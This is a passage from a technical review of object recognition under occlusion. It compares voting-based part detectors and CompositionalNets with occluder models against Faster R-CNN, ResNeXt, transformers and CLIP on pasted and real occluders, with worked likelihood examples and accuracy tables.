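Whether a correct guess about a hidden part should count depends on the purpose. A robot reaching for a door handle behind a curtain needs to know where the handle probably is, but an inspector checking whether a car has a licence plate needs a detector that doesn't assume there is one.

Whether networks are scored on an object's full outline or only on its visible region can change their ranking. In *Seeing Through the Tool*, Ho, Le and colleagues (2026) pasted surgical instruments over polyps in colonoscopy pictures and tested seven networks that outline objects. They measured the overlap with the polyp's full outline and, separately, with its visible region. On one set of pictures with 40–60% of the polyp covered, MedSAM scored slightly higher than SAM 3 on the full outline (0.640 against 0.618) but much lower on the visible region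 (0.302 against 0.724). MedSAM had filled in the area under the instrument, which happened to overlap with the hidden tissue. Ho and colleagues warn that a high score on the hidden region can come from outlining too much rather than from inferring what lies there.

VehicleOcclusion would allow a similar split, because the group knows where it pasted each occluder. One could compute AP separately for visible, partly hidden and fully hidden parts, ignoring correct detections of the other two kinds. If DeepVoting led only on fully hidden parts, it would be better at inferring the positions of parts that can't be seen. A lead on partly hidden parts would be stronger evidence that it recognises parts from an incomplete appearance.

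### Unequal context and missing scores

The detectors were also trained with different amounts of context. Voting and DeepVoting were trained on cropped vehicles, while the strongest Faster R-CNN was trained on whole images. DeepVoting+ is the closest match to that Faster R-CNN and beats it by 9.7, 11.9 and 12.2 points under occlusion. The original DeepVoting also beats Faster R-CNN, despite being trained with less context.

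Context helps more when the vehicle is occluded. Training on full pictures raises DeepVoting's mAP by 2.0 points at L0 and by 3.6 to 4.3 points at the other levels. At L3, trains gain 8.9 points and buses 9.7, while aeroplanes and bicycles lose half a point each. Part of this benefit may arise because the group placed the occluders to cover the vehicle, which leaves much of the track beside a train visible. A real tree in front of a train often hides both.

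Neither paper reports how single visual concepts perform under occlusion. Wang and colleagues omitted them to save space, and Zhang and colleagues did so because the concepts already performed much worse on uncovered vehicles. We therefore don't know how reliably a concept fires when an occluder covers a corner of its patch. The closest substitute is the support vector machine, which also judges one grid position at a time. It keeps only 25% of its accuracy at L3, which suggests that voting is robust because it combines many positions. But the comparison is indirect, because the support vector machine may have learned weights that are unusually sensitive to occluders.

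### Pasted objects and real obstacles

Pasting is well justified because nobody knows the true extent of a hidden object in a real image. Ho and colleagues make this point about tissue in surgical recordings, and it also applies to a car behind a hedge. But a pasted object has a sharp outline, casts no shadow and often has the wrong lighting, and a network might respond to any of these. Wang and colleagues list a set of pictures with real occlusion among their plans for future work.

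The kind of obstacle also matters. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) tested image classifiers on real and artificial occlusion. The classifiers, especially convolutional networks, were far less accurate than people when the object was visible only through holes in something like a fence or foliage. Voting could be vulnerable to this because it relies on some feature vectors being undisturbed, and each vector depends on a patch up to 100 pixels wide. Four solid objects leave whole patches clear, but the bars of a fence could run through nearly every patch while covering much less of the car.

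*Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) likewise found that robustness to uniform masks does not guarantee robustness to real-world occlusion. In that study, a two-stage voting model recognised occluded objects better than ordinary convolutional networks did, and its results were closer to people's. This supports the idea behind voting, although the task was to name whole objects rather than to locate parts.

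### Training on covered objects

All these comparisons follow the group's rule of never training a detector on images with occluders. The test therefore cleanly measures how well a detector generalizes to occlusion, but it puts Faster R-CNN at a disadvantage, because in practice an engineer would train it on occluded images too. The published comparisons include no Faster R-CNN trained on occluded vehicles, so they can't show whether voting would outperform it.

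Current work often trains networks to handle occlusion instead. In *Segment Anything, Even Occluded*, Tai, Shih and colleagues (2025) built a synthetic collection of 300,000 pictures to train a network that outlines whole objects, including their hidden areas. In *Leveraging Multi-View Weak Supervision for Occlusion-Aware Multi-Human Parsing*, Bragagnolo, Terreran and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline the body parts of overlapping people, using views from several cameras. People who overlap in one view may appear apart in another. Under occlusion, the extra views gave a modest improvement of up to 4.2% relative to the same network without them.

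The benefit of training with occluders doesn't always extend to heavier occlusion. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) covered random patches of its training images and tested the model on vehicles and other objects, using the same three ranges of coverage as VehicleOcclusion. The model was the best of those compared at L1 and within half a point of the best at L2, but it fell behind at L3. The models also differed in image resolution and training data, so the patches may not fully explain the results.

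The most direct test of the group's rule comes from robotics. In *Utilizing Inpainting for Keypoint Detection for Vision-Based Control of Robotic Manipulators*, Chatterjee, Mullur and colleagues (2026) trained Keypoint R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, to find five points on a robot arm. When objects blocked the view, the version trained on uncovered pictures found 73% of the points. Training on artificially covered pictures solved most of the problem in this setting. That version reported all of the points and was off by more than 10 pixels in only 3% of cases.

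But both versions had trained in front of a black backdrop. Chatterjee and colleagues repeated the test in a cluttered laboratory, adding to both versions a filter that tracks the points over time. The version trained on covered pictures was then off by more than 10 pixels on 71% of the points, compared with 31% for the version trained on uncovered pictures. This fits Wang and colleagues' worry that a network learns particular occlusions instead of learning to cope with occlusion in general. However, the scoring favours the version trained on uncovered pictures, because that version produced the reference positions from unobstructed views. The average error was lower for the version trained on covered pictures, at 23 pixels compared with 27.

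## Recognising whole occluded objects from clustered features

A classifier can name a partly covered object without finding its hidden parts if the visible evidence is enough to rule out the other classes. In Yuille's group, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) built a classifier for this task in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, using the same kind of clusters as the voting method, and Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended the work in a journal paper of the same title. The classifier, a CompositionalNet, keeps the convolutional layers of a network such as VGG-16 but replaces the fully connected layers with a generative model. This model computes the probability of the observed feature vectors under each class, and the classifier predicts the class that makes them most probable.

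### A template for each class and view

The building blocks are the centres of a vMF mixture, which the papers call vMF kernels. For a given class and view, the feature vector fᵢ at grid position i has the likelihood

P(fᵢ | object) = Σₖ αᵢₖ C exp(κ μₖ·fᵢ)

Here μₖ is the centre of cluster k. The concentration κ is 30 for all clusters, so C is constant. The coefficient αᵢₖ is roughly the probability that concept k appears at position i, and the coefficients at each position add up to one. The coefficients for all positions together form a template. In a side view of a car, for example, the wheel concepts have high coefficients near the two lower corners and low ones near the roof.

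Multiplying the likelihoods of all positions gives the likelihood of the whole grid. This treats positions as independent once the class and view are fixed, although neighbouring patches share most of their pixels. The model therefore counts one visible wheel several times, as voting does.

Parts shift across the picture as the camera moves around an object, so a single template per class would blur. The method instead learns four templates per class by grouping training pictures in which similar concepts are active in the same places, and it uses the template that best fits the test picture. The four templates for cars, bicycles and buses matched distinct camera directions, even though the method uses no viewpoint labels. The match was less clear for aeroplanes, which Kortylewski and colleagues attribute to aeroplanes varying in several angles at once.

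After this clustering, training adjusts the centres and templates to reduce a loss with three terms. The first penalises wrong class predictions, the second keeps the centres close to the feature vectors, and the third keeps the templates probable given the training pictures. The journal version leaves the convolutional layers fixed, so the feature vectors can't collapse onto the centres, which was the risk when Wang and colleagues trained the layers and centres together.

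### A second model for whatever covers the object

A bush in front of a wheel produces feature vectors that are improbable under a car template. Because the likelihoods multiply, a few such positions can outweigh all the others. The group therefore added an occluder model:

P(fᵢ | occluder) = Σₖ βₖ C exp(κ μₖ·fᵢ)

It uses the same clusters, but the coefficients βₖ don't depend on the position, since an obstacle can be anywhere. The group learned five sets of coefficients from natural images that contain none of the target objects. Some sets fit plain surfaces best and others fit textures, and the best-fitting set applies. At each position, only the larger of two terms counts:

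sᵢ = max( ln[(1 − π) P(fᵢ | object)], ln[π P(fᵢ | occluder)] )

Here π is the assumed probability that a position is covered. The score of a class is the sum of sᵢ over all positions, for the view that fits best. (Both papers print the score as a sum of the larger likelihoods themselves, without the logarithm or π. That formula doesn't follow from their model, in which likelihoods multiply.)

The following example, with invented coefficients, uses three clusters and the position where a car's front wheel usually appears.

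| Model | Wheel | Painted panel | Foliage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, at this position | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Train, at this position | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Occluder, at any position | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Suppose the wheel is visible and its feature vector has cosines of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 with the three centres. With κ = 30, the exponentials are e²⁷, e²¹ and e¹⁸. Dividing all three by e²⁷ and dropping the constant C leaves 1, 0.0025 and 0.0001. The likelihood for "car" is then 0.80 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.0025 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.800. If a bush covers the wheel, the cosines might be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 instead.

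| The position shows | Car | Train | Occluder | ln(car/occluder) | ln(train/occluder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a wheel | 0.800 | 0.052 | 0.101 | 2.07 | −0.66 |
| a bush | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.601 | −4.04 | −1.09 |

Without the occluder model, the visible wheel would favour "car" over "train" by ln(0.800/0.052) = 2.74. The bush, which covers one position, would cancel this by favouring "train" by 2.95, because trees often stand beside trains in the training pictures. With the occluder model and π = 0.5, the wheel favours "car" by 2.07 and the bush favours neither class.

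The result depends on π. At π = 0.2, both object models gain ln 4 = 1.39 relative to the occluder model. The train template then fits the bush better than the occluder model does, by 0.30, so the bush again counts as weak evidence for a train.

### How this differs from ignoring missing parts

The occluder term is the same for every class, so subtracting it from all the scores doesn't change the prediction. The remaining score is

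Σᵢ max(0, ln[(1 − π) P(fᵢ | object) / (π P(fᵢ | occluder))])

Like the clipping in the voting method, this lets a position add evidence for a class but not subtract any. Voting clips each concept's vote separately, but a CompositionalNet combines all the concepts at a position before clipping, so evidence for and against a wheel in the same patch can offset each other. It also sets the zero point by how well an obstacle would fit the patch, whereas voting compares matches near the part with matches elsewhere.

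The occluder model does not solve the problem of the shop window above an empty pavement. Pavement probably fits the occluder model about as well as a bush does, so clearly absent wheels lower the score for a car no more than hidden wheels do. This matters little for crops that always contain a vehicle, but it matters more for detection, which must also decide whether there is a vehicle at all.

The model has a practical advantage over clipping because it produces a map of covered positions, which can be compared with the true outlines of pasted occluders. Kortylewski and colleagues made this comparison and found the maps more accurate than those of an older cluster-based model, although pasted objects were harder to locate than plain boxes. They scored only correctly classified pictures, which probably makes the maps look more accurate than they are, because the model is more likely to misclassify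 a picture when it misses the occluder.

### Accuracy with pasted occluders

The test images add white boxes, noise and textures to the occluders in VehicleOcclusion. The group trained every network only on unoccluded vehicles. The table gives the percentage of vehicles classified correctly when the occluders are pasted objects.

| Classifier | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.2 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 62.2 |
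| CompositionalNet on VGG-16, pool-4 | 97.4 | 95.5 | 92.5 | 88.1 |
| CompositionalNet on VGG-16, pool-5 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 88.1 | 72.8 |
| ResNeXt | 99.7 | 94.5 | 76.7 | 55.9 |
| CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | 99.7 | 98.0 | 93.0 | 83.3 |
| Older cluster-based model | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 87.1 |

At L3, the pool-4 version reduces VGG-16's error rate from 37.8% to 11.9%. ResNeXt, a newer convolutional network, is slightly more accurate than VGG-16 on uncovered vehicles but less accurate at L3. Its compositional version is 27.4 points more accurate at L3 than ResNeXt alone.

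The group's older model, published in 2019, replaces the feature vectors with a binary code much like the one Wang and colleagues had suggested. At L3 it is only one point behind the pool-4 CompositionalNet. So on this test, the older model already had most of the robustness to heavy occlusion, and the new model's main gain was 5.3 points on uncovered vehicles.

Pool-5 does better than pool-4 on uncovered vehicles but scores 15.3 points lower at L3. This may be because each pool-5 vector has a receptive field 212 pixels wide, so four scattered objects disturb nearly all the vectors, while many of the 100-pixel fields at pool-4 stay clear. With white boxes as occluders, pool-5 scores higher even at L3 (90.1% against 86.3%), perhaps because a plain surface disturbs the features less. Kortylewski and colleagues also combined the two layers, which gave 99.3% on uncovered vehicles and 88.4% at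 L3.

### What the clustering contributes

DeepVoting did not settle how much clustering matters. Kortylewski and colleagues tested this more directly in the journal paper by removing the two likelihood terms from the training of the ResNeXt version. They averaged the results over all occlusion levels and occluder types.

| Training | Mean accuracy | L3, pasted objects |
|---|---|---|
| Both likelihood terms | 94.1 | 83.3 |
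| Without the template term | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| Without the clustering term | 90.1 | 77.6 |
| Without either term | 84.4 | 58.3 |
| Clustering only, no further training | 87.0 | 67.9 |
| Ordinary ResNeXt | 83.4 | 55.9 |

Without either term, the CompositionalNet is hardly more robust than ResNeXt, even though it still has templates and an occluder model, so the architecture alone is not enough. Training it only to name objects correctly even removes some of the robustness that the initial clustering provides.

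The clustering term contributes more than the template term. But both terms also keep the model close to its starting point, and the comparison doesn't include any other way of doing this, such as penalising large changes to the centres, which might have worked nearly as well. All the versions start from clusters, so the test doesn't measure how a model with randomly chosen centres would perform.

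Kortylewski and colleagues also tested the kernels as part detectors, using Bau and colleagues' network dissection method with only object-part labels. They counted the units that matched each part in the layer below the kernels, in the kernels after clustering, and in the kernels after training. Clustering removed matches with irrelevant parts such as "pot" and "cap" and added matches with vehicle parts such as "door". Training then reduced the number of kernels per part, which they interpret as less redundancy.

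This is weak evidence that the kernels detect parts better than single filters do. The group fitted the kernels to vehicle pictures, while the filters came from a network trained on 1,000 classes, so a shift towards vehicle parts would be expected anyway. A count of matching units also doesn't show how well the best unit detects a part. A drop in matches after training could equally mean that some kernels no longer correspond to parts.

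Robustness to occlusion also depends on more than locating the occluder. The ResNeXt version classified heavily occluded vehicles more than ten points more accurately than the pool-5 version of VGG-16, although both located the pasted occluders about equally well. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that ResNeXt's features change less when something covers the object, which makes the object easier to classify but the covered positions harder to detect.

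### Real obstacles and training with pasted ones

To test on real occlusion, the group cropped vehicles from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with object outlines. Only 73 of these vehicles are 60–80% covered. The table gives the percentage accuracy on those pictures.

| Training pictures | ResNeXt | CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | Difference in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered, from PASCAL3D+ | 75.3 | 87.7 | 9 |
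| Uncovered, from MS-COCO | 73.9 | 91.8 | 13 |
| MS-COCO with pasted occluders added | 89.0 | 91.8 | 2 |

The advantage seen with pasted objects also appears with real ones, as long as neither network trains on covered vehicles. The first row alone would be weak evidence, but the 306 vehicles at L2 show the same advantage, 85.9% against 93.5%, a difference of 23 pictures.

Training on images with pasted occluders removes nearly all of the difference between the two networks. At L3, it raises ResNeXt's accuracy by 15 points and leaves the CompositionalNet's unchanged. After this training, the CompositionalNet correctly classifies about nine more of the 1,147 vehicles across the three occlusion levels than ResNeXt does, but about twelve fewer of the 2,036 unoccluded ones. These results give little reason to prefer the CompositionalNet when occluders can be added to the training images.

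Even with the same added pictures, the older VGG-16 reaches 80.8% at L3, compared with 90.4% for its pool-5 CompositionalNet. The kind of added occluder also matters, since VGG-16 reached only 75.3% when Kortylewski and colleagues masked random squares instead of pasting objects and textures.

The results for detection are different. The journal paper compares against a Faster R-CNN trained on covered objects, a comparison that was missing for parts. The table gives AP for whole vehicles in MS-COCO. The context weight sets how much the surroundings count relative to the object.

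| Detector | L0 | L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, uncovered training pictures | 77.2 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, training pictures with pasted objects | 82.5 | 45.6 |
| CompositionalNet, context weight 0.5 | 81.6 | 40.4 |
| CompositionalNet, context weight 0.2 | 86.8 | 59.6 |
| CompositionalNet, context weight 0 | 89.4 | 54.4 |
| CompositionalNet, context weight 0, Faster R-CNN's proposals | 60.0 | 38.6 |

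At its best setting, the CompositionalNet leads the specially trained Faster R-CNN by 14 points at L3, but this lead depends on the context weight. At a weight of 0.5, the CompositionalNet scores lower than the Faster R-CNN, and the paper singles out 0.2 based on these test results.

The last row shows a weakness of templates. Proposals tend to enclose only the visible part of an object, so the template no longer lines up with the object. The CompositionalNet avoids this by having the concepts vote for the object's centre and two corners of its bounding box.

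### More classes

The vehicle tests have few classes, and vehicles are rigid, which suits a template. The group therefore ran a larger test on ImageNet, pasting objects onto the test pictures to occlude them. The ResNeXt had trained on pictures with randomly masked squares, while the CompositionalNet, which had 1,024 kernels, had trained only on unoccluded pictures. With 100 classes, the accuracies were as follows.

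| Classifier | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 97.1 | 53.0 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| CompositionalNet | 94.2 | 56.1 | 32.6 | 16.0 |

The CompositionalNet is better at every level of occlusion, but it makes twice as many errors on clear pictures (5.8% against 2.9%). ResNeXt is better if more than about half the pictures are clear and the rest are lightly covered. At L3 both networks fail on most pictures. The CompositionalNet's lead at L3 is also smaller than with 25 classes, where a CompositionalNet with 512 kernels reached 31.3% and ResNeXt 20.7%. ResNeXt might have closed some of the gap if it had trained with pasted objects, as it did on MS-COCO.

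### Where discriminative networks stand now

The CompositionalNet's 2020 lead does not hold against current networks. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) compared a CompositionalNet with convolutional networks and vision transformers in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*. They used images of 23 object classes, cropped from videos with real occlusion, and trained all the networks on uncovered objects only, as Yuille's group had done. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Swin is a vision transformer, trained partly on blends of two pictures.

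| Classifier | Uncovered | Up to half covered | More than half covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 66.7 | 50.8 | 32.1 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 60.9 | 43.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1 | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| Swin | 89.4 | 76.0 | 59.7 |

The CompositionalNet had the lowest accuracy of all the models at every level of real occlusion. It didn't regain its lead with pasted objects either. When more than half of the object was covered, it reached 43.7%, compared with 48.0% for VGG-16 and 73.1% for Swin. On a smaller set of pictures that people also classified, Swin scored 77.2% and people 80.0% on the most heavily covered objects.

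Kassaw and colleagues attribute the reversal to the greater variety of scenes and classes. The CompositionalNet is already 8.8 points behind VGG-16 on uncovered objects, which supports this explanation. Many of the classes are animals, whose parts move relative to each other, and four fixed templates per class describe them poorly. Kortylewski and colleagues had named such objects as a problem for future work. The study doesn't include the 2020 vehicle pictures, where templates work best, so its results don't show how far a transformer would close the gap on them.

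*A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* (Kaushik, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2024) reports that CompositionalNets also do badly when weather, texture or shape differ from the training pictures. Its method re-estimates the kernels on unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, keeping them close to the old kernels, and then relearns the templates from the original labelled pictures. On vehicles with artificial snow and L3 occlusion, these two steps raised accuracy from 21.0% to 48.0%, and training the model on its own predictions then raised it to 52.3%. This fits the earlier finding that the clusters capture local appearance, since snow changes how a wheel looks but not where it is.

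On real pictures with several such changes combined, the adapted model reached 50.1% at L3, compared with 41.5% for the original CompositionalNet and 47.7% for the best discriminative method, which also uses unlabelled pictures from the new conditions. The cluster-based approach still leads, but only by 2.4 points, and the methods it was compared with were mainly built on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 rather than large pretrained transformers.

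Kassaw and colleagues found that accuracy fell at about the same rate for every model, so the best way to improve a network under occlusion might be to improve it on clear pictures. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, found an exception in two CLIP networks whose accuracy fell at different rates under artificial snow. CLIP networks learn from pictures with captions and can classify objects by comparing a picture with class names. A convolutional CLIP and a transformer CLIP of similar size both named 34.8% of uncovered vehicles correctly. Averaged over all levels of snow coverage, the transformer kept 60% of that accuracy and the convolutional network kept 38%. With one large grey area sliding across the picture, the transformer kept 75% and the convolutional network kept 72%.

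The largest transformer in that study correctly named 88.5% of the uncovered vehicles and kept 77% of that accuracy when vehicles were partly covered, averaged over all types of occluder. But the share of accuracy kept can mislead, because it can fall even when accuracy on covered vehicles does not. Training a classifier on top of a fixed CLIP network raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, while the share it kept under snow fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy under snow of 30% before training and 32% after.

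Scattered obstacles remain difficult even for transformers. Kassaw and colleagues found that, relative to people, Swin did worse with obstacles of four pixels or less than with larger ones covering the same area. Swin divides the picture into patches of 4×4 pixels, so small obstacles can disturb every patch. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026) reports that a small CLIP transformer failed once such obstacles covered more than 30% of the picture. After a separate method reconstructed the scene from video, the same network made no errors when obstacles covered less than 90%.

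Modelling the occluder helps even large pretrained networks. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) trained DINOv2 to distinguish 196 types of car and covered the test pictures with foliage, smoke or rubble. Foliage and rubble hurt recognition more than grey areas of the same size, so distracting texture causes errors as well as missing information. The method compares each patch with patches from clear reference pictures, paints over those that match poorly, and picks a network trained for the amount of coverage it finds. Averaged over levels of coverage, it scored 23.7 points higher than training on clear pictures and 18.5 points higher than training on pictures covered with vegetation.

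The idea is close to the 2020 occluder model, but it needs neither clusters nor templates. It is less reliable under heavy occlusion, where reliability matters most. A covered pixel got a higher occlusion score than an uncovered one in 96% of comparisons when foliage covered 20% of the picture, but in only 67% when foliage covered 80%.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also reason poorly about what is hidden. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 of them with questions such as whether a bottle is partly covered or how many tyres a half-hidden truck has. All did much worse than people, and many scored close to chance when asked whether an object was covered at all. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier. In the more recent *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole, GPT-5.5 solved 18% of 60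 items and Qwen3.7-Plus 30%, while two people averaged 67%. Neither benchmark measures how often a model can name a partly covered car, which requires less reasoning about the hidden part.
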